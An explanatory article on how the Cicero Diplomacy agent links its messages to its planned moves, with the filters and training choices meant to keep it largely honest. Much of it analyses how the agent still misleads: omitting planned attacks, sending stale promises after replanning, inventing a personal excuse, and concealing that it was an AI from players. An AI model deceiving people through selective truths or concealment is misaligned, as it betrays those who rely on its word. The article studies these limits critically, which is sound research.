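# How Adam Lerer and the Cicero team tied an AI's messages to its plans to keep it honest

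## What Lerer and his co-authors set out to build

Cicero is an AI agent that researchers at Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players bargain in private and then all move at once. Between August and October 2022, it played 40 games in an online league and averaged more than double the score of its human opponents. The researchers had not told these people that one player was a program. That December, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues described Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, published in the journal *Science*. They report that it reached human-level play while they controlled its messages so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Adam Lerer was one of the paper's four corresponding authors.

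The claim about honesty is the surprising one, because Diplomacy allows lying and Bakhtin and colleagues themselves call dishonesty commonplace in the game. One would expect an agent that tells its rivals the truth to lose to people who lie to it, though how far this is true depends on the rules.

### The rules and the score

The board is a map of Europe divided into 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. Each player runs one power (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey) and commands armies and fleets, one to a region. At the end of each game year, a player with more centres than units may build new units, and a player with fewer must disband some. Gaining centres therefore helps a player build the units needed to capture more. A player who holds 18 of the 34 centres, a majority, wins outright.

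On a normal turn a unit can hold its ground, move to a neighbouring region, or support another unit's hold or move; a fleet can also carry an army across water. Support decides most fights because all units are equally strong. One army attacking one defender produces a standoff, but an army supported by a second unit pushes out an unsupported defender. The supporting unit may belong to another player, and in practice a player can rarely get far without talking a neighbour into helping.

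Before the spring and autumn moves, players negotiate privately, two at a time. Then they all submit their orders simultaneously. No rule requires them to keep their promises. If England has agreed to support a French army's move into Belgium, France learns whether England kept its word only when the orders are revealed, too late for France to change its own.

Few games reach 18 centres. In Cicero's games play stopped at the end of 1908, eight game years after the start, and the players divided the points by a sum-of-squares rule. A player with n₁ centres received the share

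n₁² / (n₁² + n₂² + … + n₇²).

Suppose five players survive with 12, 10, 6, 4 and 2 centres. The squares of those numbers add up to 300, so the leader gets 144/300, or 48%, of the points with about 35% of the centres, and the runner-up gets a third. This scoring gives the leader a reason to break a promise to the runner-up on the last turn. Taking one more centre from the runner-up would raise the leader's share of the points to 55%, and the runner-up could not retaliate afterwards.

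The game also gives players a reason to cooperate. The seven players' shares always add up to 100%, but any two players can increase theirs together by taking from the other five. In Cicero's league, a good second place was worth a lot, and a reliable ally was one way to get it. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a later, critical essay on the forum LessWrong, doesn't fit that scoring, because it treats the game as functionally zero-sum, with nothing gained by coming second rather than last.

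Strong players therefore find the claim about honesty less odd than beginners do. Noam Brown, another of the corresponding authors, explains in Popular Science's *Meta's new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* that newcomers think Diplomacy is about deception, while experienced players think it is about trust. A neighbour who believed a lie in 1902 can refuse to help the liar for the remaining six years of the game. But *We need to talk about Cicero* quotes Siobhan Nolen, president of the North American Diplomacy Federation, as saying that top players choose their moments to be ruthless.

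### Why practice against itself was not enough

Before dealing with honesty, the team had to find out how to train an agent that people would work with. Many of the programs that have beaten people at games learned by self-play, which means playing a huge number of games against copies of themselves and shifting towards whatever does well. In principle, this is enough for a finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, Go or two-handed poker. In these games, certain self-play algorithms converge on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, provided the game is balanced between the sides. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who chooses among the three signs at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, without needing to know anything about them.

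The guarantee no longer holds once players can gain by cooperating. Two copies of a program that learn to drive together may settle on the left-hand side of the road. They never hit each other, so more training gives them no reason to change, but they would be dangerous on a French motorway, where people drive on the right. Bakhtin and colleagues say that without human data, self-play carries no guarantee of doing well with people, even with infinite computing power. In earlier experiments, agents that learned to communicate through self-play did well at their tasks, but in a language that people could not interpret.

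This argument concerns what self-play can guarantee, and it doesn't show that self-play must fail in every game with more than two players. The authors acknowledge in a note that self-play from scratch was enough to reach superhuman play in multiplayer poker, and they suggest this may be because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate. If so, the number of players matters less than whether they need one another, and it takes an experiment to find out whether self-play is enough for a given game.

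The team had tested self-play on "no-press" Diplomacy, the variant without dialogue, in which players only submit orders. An algorithm that was superhuman in two-player versions of the game performed poorly in games with several people. The team's explanation is that it had learned a way of playing that conflicted with what potential human allies expect. The result alone doesn't prove this, since the seven-player game is also much larger than the two-player one. But the team also found that agents without dialogue needed to stay close to human play to do well with people, as one would expect if unfamiliar conventions were the problem. In a Reddit Q&A on 8 December 2022, Brown, posting through the account MetaAI_Official, gave retaliation as an example of human behaviour that pure self-play had failed to anticipate. According to Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, an early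 version trained on games without dialogue was so ruthless that people found it hard to collaborate with.

The obvious alternative is to imitate people by training a model on records of their games to predict what a person would do in a given position. The team had records of 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net. Such a model picks up human conventions, but it tends to play no better than the people it copies, and false messages can easily mislead it. Meta AI's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), describes a player who writes that he is glad Cicero has agreed to move its unit out of Paris. In the records, messages like this appear only after a real agreement, so a pure imitator might leave Paris even if it had agreed to nothing and the move was a blunder.

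The team set out to build an agent that improves by self-play but is penalized for straying too far from how people play. Their ambition went beyond board games. Bakhtin and colleagues cite researchers on cooperative AI who hold that perfectly harmonious interests are rare in real life, and that bargaining, mistrust and commitment are therefore part of the problem of cooperation from the start. Meta AI's *AI at Meta presents Cicero* describes a future in which agents teach people skills and negotiate on their behalf, work that requires coping with how people actually behave.

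### Lerer's part

The *Science* paper lists its 26 authors alphabetically, so their order does not show how much each contributed. The statement of contributions lists Lerer among the 19 people who developed the algorithms, code and experiments, and among the 15 who wrote the text. It does not attribute specific ideas to individuals, so credit for the design belongs to the group.

Lerer's earlier papers show how long he had been working on the problem. His homepage lists a 2017 paper with Alexander Peysakhovich on using deep reinforcement learning (training a neural network by trial and reward) to maintain cooperation in social dilemmas, where each party is tempted to act selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. A second paper with Peysakhovich, from 2019, covers learning existing social conventions. Its method mixes self-play with imitation so that an agent joining a group adopts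 the group's habits instead of inventing its own. Bakhtin and colleagues describe this method as similar to the planning method inside Cicero. A 2020 paper covers using search, meaning computation during play, to improve strategies in cooperative games where no player sees everything. ML Anthology's *Lerer, Adam*, a list of his publications, adds a 2022 workshop paper that applied search and learning, both kept close to human behaviour, to coordination between people and AI.

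Work on Diplomacy without dialogue went on at the same time. A 2020 paper reached human-level play by searching for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The 2021 paper *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* dropped human data, and its algorithm excelled with two players but gave disappointing results in games with several people. The 2022 successor used human data again, this time to restrain self-play, and reached expert level. By the time they worked on Cicero's dialogue, Lerer and several of his colleagues had also seen in Diplomacy without dialogue that self-play needed human data to work well with several people.

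Lerer himself has left little on record about Cicero's honesty. In a clip titled "Using honesty as a tactic" on Meta AI's page of gameplay videos, Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who worked on the project, and "Adam" (Lerer is the only Adam among the paper's authors) discuss honesty as a source of Cicero's strength. The two answers signed AL in the Reddit session are about other topics. In one, AL predicts that a system able to read the rules of any game and play it passably was two or three years away. In the other, AL explains that if a player proposes an unexpected move, Cicero's planner evaluates it and plays it if it is good.

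*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, another LessWrong essay, quotes Lerer on why the team "abandoned" deception. He wrote that Cicero "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying", meaning that it could not tell how much a lie would damage later cooperation with the player it had lied to. The essay raises the possibility that the team had first tried to build a liar. Popular Science reports that early versions were more openly deceptive and played badly, and that play improved after the researchers added filters to reduce the lying. The deception may not have been planned, however, since Goff told Vice that the language model had to overcome how common human lying was in its training data.

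Goff and Lerer give different reasons for honesty. Goff thinks honesty is simply the better strategy, and Cicero confirmed what he already believed as a player. Lerer's reason is a limitation of the agent. The *Science* paper supports this, stating that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn and had no model of how its messages would affect a relationship over a whole game. An agent that cannot predict how much a lie will hurt it later is better off not lying. An agent with more foresight would not necessarily reach the same policy, and might well find that some lies gain it more than they lose.

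The league also didn't test honesty directly. Emily Dinan, the third corresponding author to take part in the Reddit session, said the team had run no games against people using a language model without the planner, because such an agent would have frustrated the players and revealed itself as an AI. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) later found that Cicero won just as well with some of its ability to communicate removed.

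### What "honest" can mean here

Popular Science ran a headline saying Cicero could use deceit, while Vice ran one saying it had learned not to lie. Both can be defended, because honesty can mean several things, and a Diplomacy player can be honest in one sense but not in another.

A player is honest in the sense of *saying what one now plans* if a message, when sent, matches the orders the player would submit if the talking stopped there. *Keeping one's word later* is more demanding, since it requires the player to stick to the plan until the orders are in. *Not misleading by omission* requires a player to speak up when silence would leave the other with a false belief. *We need to talk about Cicero* illustrates the differences with an example in which two people sincerely agree to share a flat, and then one of them gets a dream job in another town. Taking the job breaks the agreement without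 making the original promise a lie. But if the one with the job says nothing for weeks while the other goes on planning, most people would call that dishonest.

Cicero is designed to say what it currently plans to do. It generates each message from the moves it is planning at that moment, then filters out some of the messages that don't match them. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, the remaining corresponding author, as saying that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take". He added that Cicero sometimes changes its mind. It replans whenever it sends or receives a message, and Lerer's answer about suggestions shows how easily that can undo a promise. For example, Cicero might truthfully tell France its plan, then change the plan when Germany proposes something better, and nothing in the design requires it to tell France.

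Cicero's omissions were partly deliberate. Brown said on Reddit that Cicero might strategically withhold details of its plans from a player it was about to attack. Goff gave a milder account in Vice. He said that Cicero did not volunteer such things but usually answered direct questions honestly, and that it performed better even when it announced its attacks. The article's own phrase, "totally honest", is stronger than the paper's "largely honest". Critics have since accused Cicero of plain deception, and whether they are right depends largely on which of these senses of honesty they mean.

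All of these concern only moves on the board, so they don't cover whether players knew they were negotiating with a machine. The people in the league did not know. Bakhtin and colleagues say they withheld this because they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human and expected players to treat a known bot differently. In the earlier experiments without dialogue, some players had tried to identify the agent to attack it. The team told everyone once the experiments were over. Jonathan Gratch, a researcher on negotiating agents at the University of Southern California who was not one of the authors, set a stricter standard for any use outside a game. In USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), he asks that people know they are dealing with an AI, and that it will not lie to them.

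## How Cicero's plans determine what it says

Before Cicero writes a message, its planner predicts the other players' moves and chooses a set of orders for Cicero. A language model then turns those orders into a message. When the turn ends, Cicero plays the last plan it made.

This order keeps the messages truthful only if the language model has learned to describe a plan accurately. This was difficult because the model had to learn from records of a game in which people lie.

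### What an intent is

The dialogue model, which writes the messages, began as a general language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on internet text. The team trained it further on the 40,408 recorded games in which players had talked. It learned to predict each message's wording from the board, the recent orders, the sender's conversations with all six other players and a few further facts. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), the companion to the team's *Science* paper, lists the sender's skill rating, from one to five, among those facts. During play the team fixed the rating at five so that the model would imitate the better players.

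An intent is another setting of this kind. Bakhtin and colleagues define the intent of a message as the moves that its sender and recipient would most likely make, on this turn and the next few, if the conversation ended once the message arrived. Let x stand for the board and the conversation so far, y for the message and z for the intent. The dialogue model learns

p(y | x, z),

the probability of each possible message given the situation and the intent. In training, z describes the moves that a human message implied. In play, the planner supplies z, and the model writes what a person with that plan might have written. Given an intent in which Cicero moves into Bulgaria with the other player's support, for example, it might ask for that support.

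Honesty was only one reason for this design. Dinan, posting as MetaAI_Official in the Reddit session, said that intents spared the language model most of the work of learning strategy, and even of learning which moves are legal.

An intent contains only the moves of two players. It leaves out the sender's reasons, their opinion of an ally and what a third player is about to do. The team considered richer intents that would cover third parties or set a tone, but decided against them because such intents are harder to label in human messages, harder for the planner to choose and more likely to put the language model in situations unlike its training data.

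### Learning from players who lie

The game records contain messages and final orders but no intents, so the team had to add them. Labeling each message with the orders that the two players later submitted could have taught the model to lie. For example, if England promised France to stay out of Belgium and then invaded it, the model would learn that a player who plans to invade Belgium promises to stay out. Given a real plan to invade, the model could then write a false promise. Honest players' messages can also conflict with their orders if they change plans late in the turn.

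The team therefore trained a separate model, the intent model, to infer the moves that a message implied. It learned by predicting players' orders from their conversations, so lies in the records could mislead it as well. To remove the worst of them, the team gave every turn a lie score. They used a dialogue model trained without intents to estimate how likely someone was to begin the next turn with an accusation such as "you lied to me last turn":

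L(sₜ, Dₜ) = max over i, j of Σ P(m from i to j | sₜ₊₁, Dₜ).

The sum runs over a list of such accusations m. Dₜ is the turn's conversation, and sₜ₊₁ is the situation at the start of the next turn. Each turn's score is the sum for the pair of players most likely to see an accusation. The team dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores and called the rest the "truthful" subset.

This method finds lies by predicting complaints, so it can miss a lie the victim would never notice and flag an honest change of mind that would make the victim just as angry. The 5% is a cut-off the team chose, so it is weak evidence of how often people lied.

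To label a message, the team cut the conversation off at that point and added two invented messages in which each player tells the other "I've entered those orders," so that the intent model would predict orders as if the two had agreed. In an example from the *Science* paper, England asks whether France wants the English fleet in the North Sea to support the French army in Belgium. The label for that message has the army holding in Belgium with the fleet's support. France replies that the army is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support that instead. The label for England's second message has the fleet supporting the move to Holland. Each label fits its own message, though only one can match the final orders.

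The Cicero team tested the labels on 194 messages for which they had written out the implied orders by hand. A basic intent model's predictions contained those orders 77% of the time. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy conversations raised this to 87%, adding the invented agreements raised it to 93%, and using the truthful subset raised it to 97%. Removing suspected lies brought the smallest gain, about eight of the 194 messages.

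The Cicero team used the truthful subset to train the intent model, which only labelled training data and took no part in play. The dialogue model learned from all 12.9 million messages except 20,563 held back for validation. The liars' messages stayed in, with labels that matched their words. For example, England's false promise is paired with an intent in which England stays out of Belgium, so the model learns from a liar how a sincere player would phrase the promise. Some accounts overstate the subset's role, including *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey highly critical of Cicero, which says that its creators trained Cicero itself on the subset.

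This makes Cicero's honesty depend on the labels, some of which could be wrong. When labelling a sender's moves, the intent model had access to the sender's conversations with everyone. If England has told Germany about the invasion while promising France peace, the model might label the promise with the invasion plan. The invented agreement with France should make the label more likely to match the promise. The 97% figure doesn't show how often this works, because the test didn't measure such cases separately.

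### How the planner chooses a move

During play, the planner starts from a prediction of what people would do. A policy gives a probability for each move a player might make. The anchor policy, written τ, is the policy that a model trained on human games predicts from the board and the conversation. On its own it is easy to fool, as Meta AI's example of the unit in Paris shows. The planner therefore assumes that players also care about their score. Its algorithm, piKL, treats each player i as trying to maximize

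Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

Here uᵢ is the score player i can expect from policy πᵢ if the others follow π₋ᵢ. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one policy departs from another. It is zero when πᵢ equals the anchor policy, and it grows as πᵢ favours moves that the anchor policy makes unlikely. The number λ sets how much such departures cost. The algorithm adjusts the players' policies to one another over many rounds, giving each move a a probability proportional to

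τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ).

If one move is worth λ more than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e, about 2.7.

Some opponents calculate more than others, so the planner draws λ from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, which it then adjusts for the uncertainty of the position. If a move would raise a player's expected score by 0.01, when the seven-player average is 0.143, a λ of 0.001 multiplies the odds of that move by about 22,000 before any adjustment, while a λ of 0.3 raises them by 3%. The predictions allow for both ruthless players and people who mostly do what the conversation suggests.

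Cicero gives weight to a promise from another player to the extent that people usually act on such messages and the sender wouldn't gain by breaking it. It has no lie detector for the messages it receives.

The planner makes these predictions for Cicero and one other player at a time, because conversations are private and France cannot react to a deal between Cicero and Austria that it knows nothing about. It then combines the six predictions, allowing for the likelihood that other players are also coordinating out of Cicero's sight. Finally, it chooses the move a for Cicero that maximizes

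u(a) + λ log τ(a), with λ = 0.003.

### The price of a betrayal

The second term is where Cicero's earlier words directly affect its choice. Suppose Cicero has agreed to support France into Belgium, and assume that the anchor policy gives this move a probability of 0.5 and an attack on France a probability of 0.01. Cicero attacks if doing so raises its expected score by more than

0.003 × (ln 0.5 − ln 0.01) = 0.003 × ln 50 ≈ 0.012.

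This penalty is 1.2% of the game's points, or about 8% of an average player's share. In the earlier scoring example, the leader gained about 0.07, six times the penalty, by taking one more centre from the runner-up on the last turn. Even if the anchor policy gave the betrayal one chance in a million, the penalty would be only about 0.039, still less than that gain.

Brown and colleagues similarly write that the small λ led Cicero to prefer moves consistent with its dialogue when several had similar predicted values. A promise therefore works much like a tie-breaker. An earlier step may restrain Cicero more firmly. The planner compares only 35 candidate moves for each player, the ones that the anchor policy rates most likely in a pool of 60, so a betrayal that almost no human would attempt may not be among them.

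The planner can treat other players as much more likely to keep their word. With a λ of 0.3, the same betrayal would become more likely than the promised move only if it gained 1.17, which is more than the whole game is worth. Bakhtin and colleagues chose the smaller λ for Cicero's own move to give it more freedom to deviate when the move people would most likely choose was a poor one.

The penalty for betrayal can also fall well below 0.012. The anchor policy predicts what people do, including when they break promises, and Brown and colleagues describe removing suspected lies only from the intent model's training data. If people betrayed their partners a fifth of the time in some situation, the anchor policy might give betrayal a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.01, and the penalty would drop to about 0.003.

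The expected score u doesn't make up for this, because it leaves out most of the harm a lie does to the liar. The team trained the model that estimates u through self-play without dialogue. The model receives the board and recent orders but no messages, so it cannot distinguish an attack that broke a promise from the same attack without one. This supports Lerer's remark that Cicero was poor at reasoning about how lying would hurt it in the long term.

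### Which parts of a message rest on a plan

The planner chooses Cicero's move for the current turn, and that move goes into the intent unchanged. Bakhtin and colleagues say this maximizes Cicero's honesty but risks warning an enemy about an attack. One of the filters is meant to reduce that risk.

The recipient's move in the intent is a suggestion. To choose it, Cicero first lists the moves that are plausible both in the planner's prediction and in a model of what people tend to propose in such conversations, then takes the one with the highest expected score for Cicero. "Plausible" means at least a tenth as probable as the most likely move, so if France is the recipient and its most likely move has a probability of 40%, one with 4% can qualify. Cicero is therefore "helpful", as the authors call it, only in a limited sense. The planner's prediction favours moves that serve France, which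 should rule out most terrible advice, but Cicero will suggest the plausible move that is best for itself even if another would serve France better.

The planner chooses moves only for the current turn. A model that imitates people generates the moves for later turns, given the current plan, because the team wanted to save time and considered the future too uncertain for careful optimization to matter much. If Cicero promises in autumn to support an ally next spring, the promise reflects what a person in its place would probably plan to do. In spring, the planner works out the move afresh. Lewis's statement that all of Cicero's messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take therefore holds much more strongly for the current turn than for the next.

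Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the effect of intents by giving Cicero, playing England, three plans in the same position:

- England ships an army to Belgium with French and German support, and takes Norway in a way that is friendly to Russia. Cicero asks both France and Germany for support.
- England ships the army to Norway and moves aggressively into the Barents Sea against Russia. Cicero tells Germany about both moves and asks Russia whether it minds an English army in Norway.
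- England ships the army to Norway and supports France into Belgium to keep Germany out. Cicero offers France the support, and remarks to Germany that it looks set to gain three new units unless France blocks it.

The messages change with the plan, and none contradicts it, but some could still mislead. Under the first plan, Cicero asks France for help while predicting to Germany that France will fall. Under the second, its message to Russia mentions Norway but leaves out the Barents Sea. Under the third, it tells Germany that France may stand in its way, but not that England is about to help France do so. The intent specifies the moves, and a model trained on human conversation determines which of them to mention.

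### Plans that change during the conversation

Cicero can't negotiate without replanning after each message. In another of the paper's examples, Cicero is playing France in a war with England and proposes a truce. If England accepts, the planner predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw, and Cicero pulls its fleet back and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it can't trust Cicero, the planner predicts an attack and Cicero strikes at Edinburgh. If England accepts on condition that Cicero also gives up its positions in Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies where they are.

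To measure how much talking changed Cicero's moves in the league, Brown and colleagues compared its final orders with those it would have given before any conversation. The number of supported moves it successfully coordinated with another player rose from about 2.1 to 2.6 per game. The figure for the people in those games was 3.5.

Goff, writing through the MetaAI_Official account in the Reddit session, said that Cicero "lied" only by accident, when it changed its plan after sending a message. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* counts an unannounced change of plan as a broken commitment even without intent to deceive, because the other player may still be relying on the old agreement.

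*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes a more suspicious view from the blogger Gwern, who argues that a system made of honest parts can still be deceptive. Gwern speculates that if Cicero could describe two plans equally truthfully, its planner might favour the one that tends to produce a chance for betrayal later. This is possible because the planner learned through self-play which positions lead to high scores, and a position next to an exposed ally can be one of them. But self-play involved no messages, so it could not have taught Cicero which words make an ally lower its guard.

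The speed of the league also weakened the link between plan and message. Players had five minutes to negotiate, and Cicero took 10 to 30 seconds to write a message. The team ran a separate machine for each conversation and another to update the orders. A machine writing to France started again only if France sent something new, so if a message from Germany changed the plan, France could still receive a message based on the old one. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this could make messages slightly stale. Because the machines worked independently, two players could also have received messages based on different plans at the same moment.

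### How closely the messages follow the plan

To test whether intents worked, the team compared the full dialogue model with a version without intents and another without either intents or information about the board. Two expert players judged messages from each version in 126 situations from human games. The team also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real human messages better.

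| | Conversation only | Plus board state | Plus intents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the board | 61.90% | 84.13% | 87.30% |
| Consistent with the plan | 76.19% | 83.33% | 92.86% |
| Notably high quality | 20.64% | 29.37% | 37.30% |
| Perplexity | 8.02 | 7.94 | 7.70 |

Even the version given neither the board nor the plan wrote messages consistent with the plan 76% of the time. Many messages presumably commit the sender to nothing, and a player's next move is often easy to guess from the conversation. The failures are more informative. The simplest version contradicted the plan in 30 of 126 messages, which fell to 21 when the model was given the board and to 9 when it was also given the plan.

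Both judges were among the paper's authors, and they had picked the situations for being interesting. They knew that a machine had written every message, but not which version had written each one. This makes the comparison between versions more trustworthy than the percentages.

The team's simulated games don't show that intents also win points. Against six agents that imitated people, Cicero averaged 32.0% of the points with intents and 35.5% without intents or filters. Against six copies of Cicero, the version without intents or filters scored 14.5%, almost exactly an even share among seven players. Brown and colleagues attribute the first result to a weakness in the imitators, which became friendlier the more messages they received, whatever the messages said. Removing the filters let Cicero send more messages. Games against such opponents can't show how much a careless or false message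 would hurt Cicero's results against people.

The nine remaining contradictions are about 7% of messages. Cicero sent an average of 128 messages per game, so at that rate it would contradict its own plan about nine times per game unless something blocked those messages.

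## How messages are checked before they are sent

Brown and colleagues found that even with an accurate plan to work from, the dialogue model often contradicted its earlier conversations or the position on the board, described moves that had never happened and discussed impossible plans. In one test game Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move an army to Venice and then said it was "not a fan" of the move. Italy, played by one of the paper's authors, pointed out that the move had been Cicero's own idea. Such mistakes can lose Cicero an ally. They can also lead to more mistakes, because the model imitates its own earlier messages.

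Accurate messages carry a risk too, since they can warn an enemy about an attack.

The team put a series of filters between the dialogue model and the other players. Some block nonsensical messages, one blocks messages that don't fit the plan, one blocks messages that could hurt Cicero's score, and one blocks abusive messages. The filters can reject a message but cannot rewrite it.

### Nonsense and invented events

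To train classifiers that recognise nonsense, the team made many examples of it by corrupting human messages. One method swapped names, so that an order to move to Paris became an order to move to Picardy. Another deleted one to three earlier messages from the conversation, which could turn a sensible reply into a non sequitur. For subtler errors, the team blanked out half of a message and had a weaker language model fill the gaps without seeing the board or the conversation. The resulting text was plausible but often wrong. The team also made extra examples for things the dialogue model did badly, such as counting units, using "can't" and "won't", and explaining its reasons.

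The team then trained 16 classifiers to tell real messages from spoiled ones, varying how the messages were spoiled and what information each classifier received. If any classifier scored a message above its own threshold, Cicero discarded the message. Bakhtin and colleagues report that the classifiers detected 83% of the nonsense in an evaluation set of 362 messages labelled by experts.

The classifiers also blocked many sensible messages. The team set the thresholds using 1,448 messages, 348 of them nonsense. With the final settings, the classifiers caught 90% of the nonsense but blocked 63% of all the messages. Only about 314 of the roughly 915 blocked messages were nonsense, so about 600 of the 1,100 sensible messages were blocked too. Nonsense fell from 24% of all the messages to about 6% of those that passed.

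The classifiers blocked 53% of messages in Cicero's tournament games. Losing a sensible message matters little if the model can quickly write another. A more serious concern is that the filter could favour dull messages, because one that just says "ok" has little in it that could be wrong. The team found that filtering shortened the median message by 7.3%, but by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters.

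This filter was mainly meant to catch nonsensical messages, but it may also have helped with honesty. Twelve of the 16 classifiers received the intent along with the message, so they had the information needed to detect a message that said "won't" where the plan called for "will".

The dialogue model also invented details about life outside the game. It was imitating people in the game records, who chat about their lives, their internet connections and earlier games, but it had no facts about these things to draw on. The team caught such messages with a separate list of about 100 blocked words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game". In a sample of 1,330 raw messages, this list caught ten. Simple rules against verbatim repeats and runs of very short messages caught about 14% of the same sample.

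A word list blocks only the made-up claims that someone has foreseen. Park and colleagues cite a message in which Cicero explained a ten-minute outage by saying it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Tying messages to planned moves doesn't prevent false claims like this one, because they aren't about moves.

### Comparing a message with the plan

The intent-correspondence filter deals with honesty most directly. It takes the move that Cicero plans for the current turn and asks a model that predicts moves from conversations how likely that move is, first without the candidate message and then with it. Let a be the planned move, x the board and conversation so far, and y the candidate message. In effect, the filter blocks y if

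p(a | x, y) − p(a | x) < −0.005.

Suppose Cicero is playing England and plans to support France into Belgium, and the model gives that move a 40% probability. If a candidate message says that England will stay out of Belgium, the probability might fall to 10%, and the filter would block the message. The filter would allow an offer of support, which would raise the probability, or a remark about Turkey that left the probability unchanged.

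The team tested this on 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of Cicero had played against people. Annotators had marked 20 of the messages as contradicting the plan. Brown and colleagues report that the filter caught 65% of these and blocked 24% of the others, which gives roughly these numbers:

| | Contradicts the plan | Fits the plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 13 | 238 | 251 |
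| Passed | 7 | 755 | 762 |
| Total | 20 | 993 | 1,013 |

The filter discarded a quarter of the messages, and only about one in twenty of those contained a real contradiction. This removed more than half of the contradictions, and their rate fell from 2% before filtering to 0.9% among the messages that passed.

These figures probably overstate how well the check works, because the team chose the threshold using the same 1,013 messages. They are also imprecise, because the sample had only 20 contradictions. Catching 13 of them is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%, without accounting for how the threshold was chosen.

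The number of contradictions that reached other players also depends on how many the dialogue model wrote. In the experts' comparison of dialogue models, the contradiction rate was about 7% rather than 2%. If the filter had worked equally well there, about 3.4% of the messages that passed would still have been contradictions. At 128 messages per game, that is about four contradictions per game, compared with about one at the 2% rate. The nonsense classifiers may have caught some of these. The experts had chosen interesting situations, so the lower figure may be closer to ordinary play. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

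In the live games, the filter blocked 19% of messages. A Diplomacy expert reviewed the messages it blocked in five other games, played between copies of Cicero. The expert judged that most were not clear contradictions, but thought Cicero was better off without them because many were "generic waffle". The expert found no blocked contradiction that would have helped Cicero, though the result might differ in games against people, who may be easier or harder to fool than copies of Cicero.

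The filter checks only Cicero's own move on the current turn, so a false statement about next year or about Germany's plans can pass. It may also miss the betrayals that people least expect. If the threshold applies to the plain difference in probability, as the description suggests, even a flat denial of a planned attack would pass when the model already gives that attack a probability below 0.5%, because the probability can't fall by another half a percentage point.

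### Keeping a plan from its target

Bakhtin and colleagues introduced the value-based filter to protect Cicero's own interests. It is meant to reduce "information leakage", in which Cicero reveals a compromising part of its plan to an adversary.

Cicero starts with eight candidate messages. For each one, the planner predicts how the recipient would move after reading it, then estimates Cicero's expected score from playing its planned move against that prediction. Suppose Cicero plans to attack a French centre and expects a score of 0.20 if France leaves it undefended, but 0.15 if France defends it. A message about Turkey leaves the chance of a defence at 30%, so Cicero's expected score is 0.185. A message that mentions the attack raises the chance to 80%, which lowers the expected score to 0.16.

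The filter acts only if the values of the best and worst candidates differ by at least 0.007, or by a factor of at least 1.1. The team set these thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. When it does, Cicero discards the three lowest-valued candidates and picks one of the other five at random. Brown and colleagues say they preferred this to always sending the highest-valued message because it prevented the worst blunders without restricting the dialogue too much.

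The calculation puts some limits on manipulation. The planner assumes that recipients look after their own scores, so Cicero gains little from making an offer that is too good to be true or requesting an obviously bad move. But the planner also assumes that the recipient doesn't know which move Cicero has chosen, so a message can score well because it leaves the recipient unprepared for that move.

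In a test on 127 situations, experts compared messages the filter had kept with messages it had dropped. When they had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time, which is modestly better than chance. The test measured how good the messages were as moves in the game, not whether they would help the recipient understand the situation accurately.

The filter cannot write a lie or guarantee that the attack stays secret. If five of the eight candidates mention the attack, at least two survive, and Cicero has at least a 40% chance of revealing it. But the filter can make an accidental lie more likely to be sent. Suppose one candidate wrongly denies the attack and gets past the intent-correspondence filter. It would probably have a high value because it discourages France from defending. If it survives the cut, Cicero's chance of sending it rises from one in eight to one in five.

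The two filters tend to favour the same messages when Cicero plans to help the recipient, but they conflict when it plans to attack. The intent-correspondence filter then blocks messages that make the attack look less likely, while the value-based filter tends to drop those that make it look more likely. The messages that pass both most easily are about something else. Cicero can therefore mislead France with a series of true statements that fit its plan but don't mention the attack.

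The rules for starting conversations add to this effect. The team had Cicero try to write to any player with whom it planned to cooperate that turn, for example by supporting that player's unit or attacking a common enemy, but they describe no such rule for players it planned to attack. The model that decides whether to write to a player doesn't receive Cicero's plan, so a planned attack can't directly affect its decision. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* suggests that Cicero also falls silent when the filters reject every candidate message. The value-based filter could not cause this alone, since it always leaves five of the eight candidates.

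Brown and colleagues defend the filter by comparing Diplomacy with rock-paper-scissors, where a player should not reveal a plan to play rock. They write that good communication "exercises discretion about the information revealed". This is a fair defence of secrecy in general, because no rule of Diplomacy entitles a player to hear a rival's plans. The comparison is weaker when players are already negotiating. Players of rock-paper-scissors don't expect to hear each other's next move, so they aren't misled by silence. But in Diplomacy, a neighbour who has just heard about three of England's moves may reasonably assume that the fourth is harmless.

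Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, identify this filter as Cicero's mechanism for deception. They say Cicero rejects messages that would disclose a hostile plan and sends cooperative ones while carrying out a plan that contradicts them. They define a system as deceptive if its intentional action leads someone to accept a falsehood that the system does not itself act on, whether or not anyone intended to build a deceptive system.

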